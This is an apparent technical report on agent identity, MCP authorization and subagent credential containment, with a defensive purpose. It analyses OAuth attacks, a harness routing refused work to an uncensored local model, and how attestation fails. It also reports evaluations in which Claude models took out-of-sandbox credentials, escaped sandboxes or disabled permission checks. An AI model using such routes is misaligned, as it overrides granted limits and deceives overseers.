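As of April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues, the most comprehensive IETF draft on agent identity was AIMS. It mostly combines existing standards, and its security sections had not yet been written. It is an individual submission to WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity. Anyone can submit such a draft. It expires after six months unless renewed, and it has no official standing unless a working group adopts it.

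In September, Subramanian and Sengupta listed three more IETF drafts, all still proposals. The Agent Name Service would give agents verifiable names, much as the domain name system does for websites. The Agent Identity Registry System would link separate registries and anchor identities in security hardware. The Agent Authorization Profile would extend OAuth with tokens that list an agent's capabilities. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry a request's authorization through a chain of calls and narrow it along the way.

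OAuth 2.0, mutual TLS, DPoP and SPIFFE are finished and in use. A company that adopts one of the agent-specific drafts may have to rebuild its system when the draft changes.

NIST's project has moved slowly. It took comments on its concept paper from February 5 to April 2, 2026, and received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which apply to tokens in general. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a post specifically about agents, followed on October 27. The program for Galluzzo's talk on November 10 still described the demonstration of agent identity as something NIST planned to do. NIST intends the demonstration to produce a practice guide with working examples.

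The project covers agents that companies run for themselves. Consumer agents are a harder case, because a service has little control over their identities. NIST warns that if a customer gives an agent a password, the service may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of work on authenticators for agents.

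### Registering short-lived agents

In its concept paper, NIST asks whether an agent's identity should last only for a task or stay fixed. In *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, favors giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity bound to a signature of its code and model. SpruceID, which makes identity software, told NIST that an agent's identity should persist and belong to the organization, while its permissions should be short-lived.

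Separate identities are useful for the same reason as per-task keys. If each of twenty helpers has its own identity and one deletes a file, the company can tell from the log which one did it and stop that helper without stopping the others.

The main argument against registering an identity for every helper an agent starts is that there would be too many to manage. If a company has 500 engineers and each engineer's agents start 20 helpers a day, it would add 10,000 identities a day, or 2.5 million in a year of 250 working days. Nobody could review that many, and most would be obsolete within minutes. If the clean-up failed for just 1%, the company would have 25,000 leftover identities after a year, and some might still have permissions. Companies already struggle to manage their non-human identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 of them for every human one.

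A company can resolve much of this disagreement by registering each kind of agent once and automatically giving each helper a number, a key and an expiry time. It can then identify each helper in the log and revoke its access separately, without anyone adding it to a directory. But an agent with a mailbox or permanent access to a database should probably have its own registered identity and a named owner, because somebody has to decide when its access ends.

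The two sides still differ on whether an agent's identity depends on its model. An identity that belongs to the organization stays the same when the company changes the model behind an agent, while an identity bound to a signature of the model changes.

### A parent that switches models

Suppose the parent has everything these schemes recommend, including an agent identity, an SVID and a token bound to its key. Its usual model refuses part of a job, so the harness sends that part to an uncensored model on the same laptop. The local model writes a tool call, and the harness executes it like any other.

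The code host receives a request with the parent's token and a valid signature from the parent's key. It correctly identifies the engineer, the application and the running instance. None of its checks depend on which model wrote the tool call. The code host might detect a change in the timing or order of requests, but an update to the usual model could cause the same change.

This does not refute premise 4, because the code host can enforce the token's limits without identifying the model. But the switch does defeat any rule that depends on which model is running, such as a bank's rule that only models it has tested may prepare payments.

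Attesting the program would catch some switches. SPIRE can check the hash of the harness's executable, but the choice of model is often a setting, the address to which the harness sends its prompts, and changing that address doesn't change the executable. A stricter system could include the settings in the hash. It would still miss a parent that keeps its settings unchanged and runs the local model with an ordinary command, because coding agents normally run commands.

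Hardware attestation provides only limited evidence of which models an engineer is running. A security chip can record hashes of the firmware and operating system as a computer starts, then sign the record. This shows which software the machine booted, but not which programs it ran later. The operating system can be set up to record those programs too, along with the data files they open, so the local model's weights would appear in the record. The company would need to check the record against a list of permitted files, because changing a single number in a forbidden set of weights would give the file a new hash. A local model on the engineer's other computer would not appear in the laptop's record.

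Nvidia has begun to sell a platform that combines software controls on agents with optional hardware monitoring of their identity and access, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). The hardware monitoring can only cover machines that have the necessary hardware.

### Attesting the weights

A model usually comes with a model card, which describes its training and intended use. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card doesn't cryptographically guarantee that the model somebody is running is the one it describes. Developers can also sign the weights, so that users can check the file for changes before loading it. This protects the user, but a remote service still can't tell which file the user loaded.

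Stronger evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot normally inspect or alter. The chip signs a hash of the software it loaded there. Some of Nvidia's data-center chips support this for AI models. If the loaded software checks the hash of the model's weights and signs every answer, the signatures show which model produced each answer.

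Researchers have also built cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. These proofs do not require trust in the hardware, but they are slow. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Proofs for all 17,600 actions in the July intrusion would have taken about six months at 15 minutes each.

A code host could require a receipt with every request and check that an approved model had written exactly that request. This would stop the simple switch, since the local model's tool calls would have no receipt. But the parent could paste the local model's output into the approved model's prompt with an instruction to repeat it. The receipt would be genuine, but this is proxying again, with the approved model relaying the local model's requests.

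The code host could also demand to see the prompt, which would reduce the engineer's privacy. It would then have to work out which parts of the prompt came from another model, which is hard because an agent's prompts are normally full of text from files, web pages and tools. The approved model might refuse to repeat a harmful request, but the protection would then depend on the model's training, and containment was meant to make that unnecessary.

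To rule out a hidden model, a company would have to run the whole agent, including the harness, the model and every tool, in an attested environment and allow connections only to approved services. It can do this for agents on its own servers, but not for an agent on a laptop that the engineer fully controls or for one that belongs to another company. NIST's planned project does not cover external agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues say later versions could address public-facing agents or those that belong to individuals.

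## Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's operations as tools, and an MCP client is the part of a harness that connects to the server. Once a code host has an MCP server, any harness with an MCP client can use it without a separate connector. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

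A local MCP server is a subprocess that the harness starts on the same machine. The two exchange messages through the subprocess's standard input and output, an arrangement called the stdio transport. A remote MCP server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it over the web. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP's designers originally had local servers in mind. The authorization rules came later and cover only remote servers.

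Suppose the code host in the running example runs a remote MCP server with tools for reading files, commenting on issues and publishing releases. The parent's harness has never connected to it.

### From a refused request to a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the core text of the revision of July 28, 2026, adds several steps to the usual OAuth sequence, because the client and the server may know nothing about each other:

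1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with error 401 and tells the client where to find a description of the server.
2. The client fetches the description, which lists at least one authorization server.
3. The client chooses an authorization server and fetches its metadata, which includes its issuer identifier (the address that names it) and the addresses for logging in and getting tokens.
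4. The client obtains a client ID, the name by which the authorization server will know it.
5. The client opens the engineer's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the scopes it wants, the address of the MCP server, and a value for a check called PKCE.
6. The engineer logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code and, usually, its issuer identifier.
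7. The client checks the issuer and exchanges the code for an access token.
8. The client repeats its original request with the token, and includes the token in every later request.

The refusal in step 1 might look like this:

```
401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="code-host/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="code:read"
```

If the refusal doesn't give an address, the client tries two standard locations on the MCP server. For step 3, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives a similar list of locations for the authorization server's metadata. The issuer named in the metadata must exactly match the one the client used to find it. Otherwise an attacker could publish metadata on their own site that names an honest company as the issuer.

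A malicious MCP server could also give the client the address of a machine inside the client's own network, such as the cloud service that issues credentials to other machines, and the client would send a request there. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients refuse to fetch private addresses.

### Registering the client

OAuth clients traditionally register with each authorization server in advance, but a harness may encounter servers its developers don't know about. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives an order of preference. The client uses an existing registration if it has one. Otherwise, it tries a client ID metadata document, then dynamic registration, and finally asks the user to enter the details.

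When a client uses a metadata document, its client ID is the document's web address. The harness's developer publishes the document, which lists the client's name and the addresses to which an authorization server may send an authorization code. The server fetches the document and checks the request against it, so whoever controls the web domain vouches for the client.

With dynamic registration, a program asks the authorization server for a new client ID and supplies its own name and return addresses. The July revision deprecates this method. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers that offered it and found that 114 let an anonymous program register any return address. An attacker could register an address on their own site and send the engineer a login link. If the engineer approved the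 request, the attacker would get the authorization code.

A metadata document doesn't prove which program on a laptop is requesting access. Desktop clients usually receive the authorization code at a local address, and any program on the laptop can listen at a local address. A helper could use the harness's client ID, open a login page that shows the harness's name, and collect the code if the engineer approves. The authorization server must display the host name of the return address and should warn about local ones, but the engineer will see a local address for the real harness too.

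### PKCE and the issuer check

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless by itself. The client generates a random string, the verifier, and sends only its hash in step 5. Leaving out the text encoding,

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

In step 7, the client sends the verifier with the code. The authorization server hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge. Someone who intercepts the code can't work out the verifier from the challenge. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't show support for PKCE. But 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested either accepted requests without a challenge or allowed a weaker method in which the challenge is the verifier itself.

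PKCE doesn't help if the client sends both the code and the verifier to an attacker, which can happen in a mix-up attack. If the harness uses both the code host's authorization server and one that an attacker controls, the attacker can arrange for the engineer to log in at the code host's server while the client treats the login as one at the attacker's. The client then sends the code host's code, with the verifier, to the attacker, who redeems them for a token.

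The July revision adds a check against this. The client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser and compares it, character by character, with the issuer in the response. If they differ, the client must not send the code anywhere. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers are advised but not required to include their issuer. If a server's metadata doesn't indicate that it will include an issuer and the response contains none, the client proceeds. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a future revision is expected to make the issuer mandatory.

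### Tokens for one server only

In step 5, the client sends the MCP server's address as the "resource" parameter to identify where it intends to use the token. The authorization server can then put that address in the token's audience claim. The client must send the parameter again in step 7.

An MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it. The engineer might also connect to an MCP server that draws diagrams and uses the same authorization server as the code host. Without audience checks, a malicious diagram server could use the engineer's token to read code. The code host prevents this by rejecting the token, because its audience is the diagram server. This protection depends on the authorization server using the "resource" parameter to set the token's audience. The client must send the parameter, but the authorization server may ignore it.

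MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. Suppose a separate company runs an MCP server that calls the code host's API. If the server forwarded the engineer's token, the API would have to accept tokens meant for the MCP server. Anyone who obtained such a token could call the API directly, bypassing the MCP server's rate limits and checks. The API's log might also not show that a request came through the MCP server. The MCP server therefore has to get its own token from the code host's authorization server.

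That second token can cover much more than the client's. Suppose the helper's token allows it to read only repository 17, but the MCP server's token covers all 200 repositories. Even if the code host checks every request correctly, it will accept requests for any of the 200, because the MCP server's token permits them. Only the MCP server's code keeps the helper out of the other 199. Premise 4 then depends on the MCP server applying the helper's limits before it uses its own token, and a bug in that step would make the server a confused deputy.

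### A proxy with one client identity

A more specific confused-deputy attack affects MCP servers that act as proxies for another company's service. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a proxy that has one fixed client ID at the other service but lets its own clients register dynamically. With a file-storage service behind the proxy, the attack works like this:

1. The engineer connects a harness to the proxy and approves the proxy's access at the storage service. The storage service leaves a cookie in the engineer's browser to remember the approval.
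2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, with a return address on the attacker's site.
3. The attacker sends the engineer a link that starts a login for this client.
4. The engineer clicks the link. The storage service recognizes the proxy's client ID and the cookie, skips the consent page, and sends a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy exchanges that code for its own access to the storage service, then sends a code of its own to the attacker's address.
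6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and uses the storage service as the engineer.

The engineer approved the proxy once but never approved the attacker's client. The storage service can't distinguish that client from the legitimate one because both reach it under the proxy's ID. Audience checks don't stop the attack because each token goes to the server it was issued for. PKCE doesn't stop it either, because the attacker started the login and knows the verifier.

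The proxy must therefore ask for consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends the browser to the storage service. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. In step 4, the engineer would then see an unfamiliar client asking for access to the storage service, and could refuse.

### How scopes grow during a session

A client usually starts by requesting the scopes listed in the server's first refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. The guidance gives the reason that a general-purpose client lacks information about what each scope is for, so the authorization server and the user can decide which to grant. It also says that servers should publish only a minimal list. If a server publishes every scope it supports, a client that relies on the list requests all of them.

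When a token doesn't cover a request, the server refuses with error 403 and lists the scopes the request needs. The client should then ask for those scopes together with the ones it requested before. If Cₙ is the set of scopes in the server's nth refusal, the client's nth request for authorization is

Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ ∪ Cₙ

Suppose the parent reads a file, comments on an issue and publishes a release, and each of the code host's scopes covers all 200 repositories. Counting one permission for each action on each repository gives:

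| What the parent does | Scope the server asks for | Scopes the client requests | Permissions in the new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a file | code:read | code:read | 200 |
| Comments on an issue | issues:write | code:read, issues:write | 400 |
| Publishes a release | releases:write | code:read, issues:write, releases:write | 600 |

If the parent then goes back to reading files, it still uses a token that can publish releases in 200 repositories. The procedure has no step for removing scopes the client no longer needs.

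The guidance gives two reasons for combining scopes: clients keep the permissions they already had, and servers don't need to track what each client holds. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes what happened without this rule. A test client had a token to read employee records and tried to update one. The server asked for the write scope, and the client got a new token with only that scope. Its next read failed, so it replaced the write scope with the read scope, and the browser opened login pages in an endless loop.

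Under the specification at the time, servers were supposed to repeat the scopes a client already had. Soormally objected that a server would have to inspect each client's token to do this, and proposed that clients combine the scopes instead. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists six authorization proposals for the July revision, including a defined rule for accumulating scopes.

The rule fixes the loop but makes the token more dangerous as the session continues. A thief who copies the token after the third request gets 600 permissions instead of 200, and so does a helper if the parent shares it. Servers can speed up this growth. The guidance recommends that they ask for related scopes along with the necessary one, to reduce the number of login pages, and allows them to include scopes the client may need soon.

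The wording also causes a problem when an engineer declines a scope. One passage has clients include previously *granted* scopes, but the step-by-step procedure has them include previously *requested* ones. A client that follows the procedure literally will ask again for the declined scope, in the same request as one that the current task needs.

A harness could avoid most of this by keeping separate tokens. It could read files with one token, get another for the release, and discard the second afterwards. Soormally's loop arose because the client threw away its old token, which this harness would keep. Under the specification, clients "should" combine scopes but don't have to, so this approach is allowed. It requires extra bookkeeping and another approval each time the parent publishes a release.

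Some clients have had the opposite problem. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that Cursor displayed the scope error but seemed to require a full logout before the user could approve more access. Having to log out gives users a reason to approve broad access at the start.

### What MCP leaves out

Authorization is optional in MCP. Remote servers "should" follow the rules above, but a server that accepts requests from anyone still conforms to the protocol. Under the specification, local servers should not use this flow and should instead take credentials from their environment. A local server then holds whatever key the user put there, and MCP adds no audience or scope restriction to that key.

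MCP also has no procedure for a client to narrow its token for a subagent. The closest guidance recommends that servers accept tokens with reduced scopes and notes that authorization servers may grant fewer scopes than a client requested. The MCP authorization extensions address background programs that run without a user and companies that manage access centrally. Neither case requires one agent to pass a smaller grant to another.

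A harness that has a refresh token can still use ordinary OAuth to request an access token with only the "code:read" scope and give it to the helper. It can also use OAuth token exchange if the authorization server supports it. But the helper's token would still cover all 200 repositories, and one from a refresh request would identify the helper as the harness. The harness also has to keep the refresh token away from the helper, which could otherwise use it to get an access token with the full scope.

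Parents and helpers can also interfere with each other through state handles. MCP has had no sessions since July 2026, so a server that must keep state between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, gives the client a handle to send back later. Servers should tie each handle to the authenticated user so that other users can't use it. But the parent and the helper act for the same user, so a helper that obtains the handle for the parent's cart can change its contents.

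### Enterprise-managed authorization

In a company, the standard flow requires every employee to approve every MCP server separately. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that gives this decision to the company's identity provider, the system that employees already use to log in at work:

1. The engineer logs in to the harness through the identity provider, and the harness receives an ID token.
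2. The harness sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to the code host's MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows access, it returns a signed statement called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
4. The harness sends the ID-JAG to the MCP server's authorization server, which verifies it and returns an access token.

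The engineer sees no consent page for the code host. Administrators can set rules by group and role, and one log covers every server. Employees can't connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

The identity provider, the client and the server all have to support the extension. The Model Context Protocol project announced that the extension was stable, with Okta as the first identity provider. Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and the first servers include Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. Anthropic describes its version as a beta for Team and Enterprise customers.

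According to the documentation, revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately across all clients. But the flow only stops new requests, and an access token from step 4 may still work until it expires.

For least privilege, the extension is most useful for setting an upper limit on access. An administrator can keep the sales database's MCP server off the list for all engineers, and no agent can override that. Within that limit, access depends on the employee's role rather than the task, so the policy won't restrict the helper to one repository. The extension also removes the consent page, where the engineer might have noticed an excessive request.

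### Revisions since March 2025

The first version of MCP had no authorization requirements. Zhou and colleagues trace how the requirements changed through November 2025, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists most of the authorization changes in the latest revision.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for remote servers, with PKCE required and dynamic registration recommended |
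| June 18, 2025 | A standard way to find the authorization server, the "resource" parameter, and required audience checks |
| November 25, 2025 | Client ID metadata documents preferred, dynamic registration kept as a fallback |
| July 28, 2026 | Issuer check, client credentials tied to the server that issued them, scopes accumulated by the client, dynamic registration deprecated |

According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the November revision also added staged consent, through the scope errors described above, and explicit approval before a client installs or runs a local server.

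Authorization has stayed optional throughout these changes. Dynamic registration went from recommended to deprecated in 16 months, and MCP's policy on removing features keeps it available for at least another year. Developers who followed the March 2025 advice may therefore still be using the registration method that Zhou and colleagues found easy to abuse.

### How many servers use OAuth

The often repeated figure that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. The researchers collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model classify each server's credentials based on its README file. The model classified 53% of servers as using static keys or tokens, 8.5% as using OAuth, and 26.4% as using credentials of an unknown type.

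The study didn't contact any running servers. It mostly concerns the credentials a server uses to reach the service behind it, such as a database key, and not how clients log in to the server. About 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real MCP server, so the percentages probably describe roughly 3,600 servers. Excluding the unknown cases, OAuth's share of the credentials rises to about 14%.

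Later accounts have confused these details. Dumbris (2026), in *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth*, says the sample came from public registries, community repositories and enterprise deployments, but Skverer drew it only from GitHub.

Zhou and colleagues give a better estimate for remote servers. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines, contacted the candidates, and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 30.45% used OAuth, 29.00% used static tokens or API keys, and 40.55% let anyone use their tools. The search would have missed servers on private networks, where companies may keep their more sensitive ones.

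*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The remaining 8.2% is close to the earlier figure of 8.5% only by coincidence, because the scan excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error. A server that follows MCP's authorization flow may respond that way, so the exclusion removed many of the servers most likely to use OAuth.

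| Study | What it examined | OAuth | Static key or token | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files, mostly about credentials for services behind the server | 8.5% | 53% | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% | 29.00% | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers that answered without an authentication error | 8.2% | Part of the other 91.8% | Part of the other 91.8% |

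Servers that use OAuth can still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested, though they tested only servers with dynamic registration, the riskiest method.

Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a company's customer database that its operator had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. A subagent with no credentials could have copied them, so premise 1 of the containment argument was false for that harm, and limiting the subagent's grant would not have prevented it.

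## Credentials a subprocess inherits or finds

Premise 2 requires that the subagent has no credential except its grant. In the running example, the parent gives the helper a token that can read repository 17 for 15 minutes, then starts the helper as an ordinary subprocess on the engineer's laptop. The token does not stop the helper from using other credentials on that laptop, and with the engineer's own logins, the helper could have all 402 permissions.

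### Where a child process finds credentials

A child on the same machine can get credentials from at least six places, even if the parent never decides to pass anything on:

- Environment variables, which a subprocess copies from its parent, are named values that often include API keys and database passwords.
- Readable files include settings, project folders and logs, and developers leave keys in all of them.
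- Command-line tools for code hosts and cloud providers usually store the engineer's login after its first use. The child can run such a tool and get the engineer's access without ever seeing the token.
- A key agent, which has nothing to do with AI agents, keeps unlocked private keys in memory. It normally signs for any program that runs under the user's account.
- The browser profile is a folder with saved passwords and the cookies that keep the engineer logged in to websites. Browsers encrypt some of this, but other programs under the same account can often get at it.
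- The cloud metadata service answers at a fixed address inside a cloud machine and gives programs there temporary credentials for the machine's role. A laptop doesn't have one, but a helper on a company's cloud server may be able to use it.

The helper can use most of these credentials without searching for them. If it needs a library from another repository and runs the usual download command, the command will probably use the engineer's stored login automatically. The download succeeds, and the model may get no indication that it used a credential outside its grant.

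The environment is the easiest of the six for a harness to control, because the harness chooses which variables to pass when it starts the child process.

### Environment filters in Claude Code and Codex

According to Anthropic's list of environment variables, Claude Code starts subprocesses for shell commands, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session). The list includes variables for an Anthropic API key and for keys to Amazon's and Microsoft's model services. A subprocess that inherits every variable also gets these keys.

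Setting CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB to 1 makes Claude Code strip Anthropic and cloud provider credentials from the environments of its subprocesses, though Claude Code itself keeps them. Other credentials, such as a code host token or a company database password, remain in those environments. The setting therefore protects the accounts used to pay for the model better than it protects the company's code. Removing every credential would break many local MCP servers, which are supposed to get their credentials from the environment.

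Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a more general setting called the shell environment policy. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese-language edition of its sample configuration, documents the options. Codex builds the environment for each command in this order:

1. It starts with the parent's full environment ("all"), a small set such as the home folder and the search path for programs ("core"), or nothing ("none").
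2. If the name filter is on, Codex removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.
3. It removes variables that match the user's own exclusions, such as every name that begins with AWS_.
4. It adds any values that the user has set explicitly.
5. If the user has written a list of permitted variables, it drops everything else.

Codex's current defaults are "all" with the name filter off, so a command gets every environment variable its parent has. Codex originally passed only the core variables. OpenAI later changed the default to the full environment but at first kept the name filter on. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), a third-party guide from April, still describes the filter as on by default, so a company that relied on that guide should check its settings.

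The guide also describes a problem that makes the filter unpopular. A tool that needs GITHUB_TOKEN fails with an authentication error, with no indication that Codex removed the variable. This gives developers an obvious reason to turn the filter off. They have a less obvious reason to turn it back on, because too much access doesn't produce an error.

Suppose the engineer's parent agent starts with the five variables below.

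| Variable | Codex defaults | Codex with the name filter on | Codex in "core" mode | Claude Code with stripping on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GITHUB_TOKEN, for the 200 repositories | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| DATABASE_URL, with the sales database's password in it | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| EMAIL_PASSWORD | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY, for the cloud account | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |
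| PATH, the places to look for programs | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The name filter removes the credential behind 400 of the engineer's 402 permissions. It leaves the other two, which are enough to query the sales database and email the figures to a stranger. A filter that checks only names can't detect a password inside a web address. A list of permitted variables is safer, because a credential with an unexpected name is then excluded by default. OpenAI's *Config basics* gives an example that passes only PATH and HOME, which holds the location of the user's home folder.

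Some environment variables hold credentials that only the harness needs. For example, a user can name the variable that contains the token for a remote MCP server, and Codex attaches that token to each request it sends to the server, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Under the current defaults, every shell command also gets a copy of the token.

A filter also has to cover every copy of the environment. By default, Codex saves a snapshot of the shell's environment so that repeated commands start faster. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (2026) reported in July that these snapshots stored API keys on disk as plain text, because the code that wrote them did not apply the environment policy's filter. A command could start with a clean environment and still read the filtered-out keys from the snapshot file. A proposed fix would apply one filter to snapshots from every type of shell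 and also remove variables whose names end in _PASSWORD, along with known cases such as DATABASE_URL.

### Why a clean environment is not enough

Even if the engineer fixes all of this and the helper starts with only PATH and HOME, it still runs under the engineer's account, so it can open the engineer's files, run the logged-in tools and get signatures from the key agent. On Linux, a program can usually also read the environment that another program under the same account started with. The parent still has its keys, so the helper may be able to read them from the parent's process even though the filter removed them from the helper's environment.

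Credentials can also be in the memory of running programs, where filtering environment variables does not protect them. *claude mythos preview*, an anonymous summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model of that name, lists cases in which the model took credentials from memory, including those for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API.

Moving a credential out of a file or the environment often doesn't keep it from subprocesses running under the same account. Codex stores its own login in a file by default but can use the operating system's keyring instead. A keyring encrypts secrets on disk, which protects them if someone steals the laptop, but with many keyrings, any program under the account can read a secret once the user has logged in. Codex and Claude Code can also run a command that fetches a fresh key when they need one. This keeps the key out of the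 environment, but a subprocess under the same account can usually run the same command.

Codex can also block commands from reading particular files. OpenAI's sample includes a profile that blocks a folder of secrets and every file ending in ".env", where keys are often stored. Such rules cover only the places somebody thought to include. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, and a rule for the usual places might have missed it.

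### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

The alternative is to run the helper where it cannot access the engineer's credentials. The next table compares the usual ways to do this.

| How the helper runs | Variables | The engineer's files and stored logins | Key agent | Metadata service, on a cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same account, clean environment | Gone from its own copy | Readable | Usable | Reachable |
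| Separate user account | Only what the parent passes | Only files open to other accounts | Normally refuses | Reachable |
| Container | Only what the parent passes | Only folders that someone shares | Only if someone shares it | Often reachable |
| Virtual machine | Only what the parent passes | Only folders that someone shares | Only if someone shares it | Its own, with its own role |

Running the helper under a separate user account is the easiest of these options. The operating system then treats the helper like another person with a login on the laptop, so the helper can't read the parent's memory or the engineer's browser profile. It can still read any file the engineer left readable by every account on the machine. On a cloud server, it can also reach the metadata service, because that service normally identifies the machine rather than the account.

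A container gives the helper its own view of the file system, containing only what someone put there. The container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose everything on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. To escape, a program inside it would need a flaw in the software that separates it from the host, or in a service it can reach. A virtual machine usually uses more memory than a container, but the smallest kind, called a micro VM, starts in a fraction of a second.

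This protection depends on what people share with the isolated helper. If a developer makes the whole home folder available in the container because a tool needs one settings file, the helper also gets the stored logins and the browser profile. The developer may pass in the full environment for the same reason. A cloud virtual machine has its own metadata service, so a company that gives the machine a powerful role also gives that role to the helper.

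Limiting network access prevents the helper from using a found credential at services that are not on an allowlist, though the credential stays where it is. In the Codex sandbox, an administrator or user can turn off network access for commands or restrict it with a proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that turning the network on without the proxy feature gives commands unrestricted access.

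OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA, refuses connections by default, whereas a laptop usually allows them. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, its proxy permits only declared addresses and programs, and the default policy fully supports Claude Code but doesn't support Codex. Anyone who wants to run Codex there must first write a complete policy.

A list of permitted network addresses would stop the helper from reaching the sales database and the email service. It would not protect the other 199 repositories, because the helper needs to reach the code host and could use the engineer's token there if it found one. Only keeping the engineer's token out of the sandbox prevents this.

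For this job, the engineer could have the parent download repository 17, copy it into a virtual machine with no network, and start the helper there without a token. The helper would have no grant or inherited login, though it would still have any password a developer left in the repository. This works when the parent knows in advance which files the task needs. A helper that has to look up the repository's history or open issues needs some connection.

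In those cases, it helps to have an intermediary outside the sandbox hold the credential and make the permitted requests, as MiniScope does. The helper can then use the credential but can't copy it, post it somewhere or keep it after the task. The intermediary must reliably recognize each helper, because if it served any program on the laptop, a helper could use the parent's access. It must also check every request against the helper's own limits, as an MCP server must do for its clients when it holds a broader token than they do.

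### How often models use credentials nobody gave them

A leaky sandbox matters more because models sometimes use credentials they were not granted. Anthropic has tested for this by giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

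A rate of 3.1% is low for one task but adds up over many. If tempting situations are independent, Mythos 5.2 has a 50% chance of using something from outside at least once in 22 of them (1 − 0.969²²). For Mythos 5, the chance would pass 50% by the second situation. How often such situations arise in real tasks depends on how many spare credentials a company leaves within reach.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports much higher numbers for a related behavior. Siren is an Anthropic evaluation that weakens a model's sandbox and places something outside it that would help the model finish its task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behavior far less often than earlier models did. Pogorelec's figures may come from the same evaluation, and if so, they probably count only the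 more serious behavior. The higher figures matter more for premise 2, because a helper that reaches outside to finish its task has already gone beyond its grant, even if its motives were harmless.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96% with three simple measures: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it tools for reporting weaknesses, and separately checking actions before they run. A 96% cut would bring a rate of one in three down to about 1.3%. The first two measures take almost no effort, so there is little reason to skip them, but they depend on the model's cooperation, which containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

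The test results may also be too favorable. Pogorelec reports that, more often than other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 generated statements that it might be in a test, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

Figures from ordinary work are lower, although they measure different things. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around permission checks, or started subagents with checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions in internal use. It did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. A completion is one model response, and a long task can contain hundreds. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% would allow the behavior in up to 2% of tasks. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated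 low-severity.

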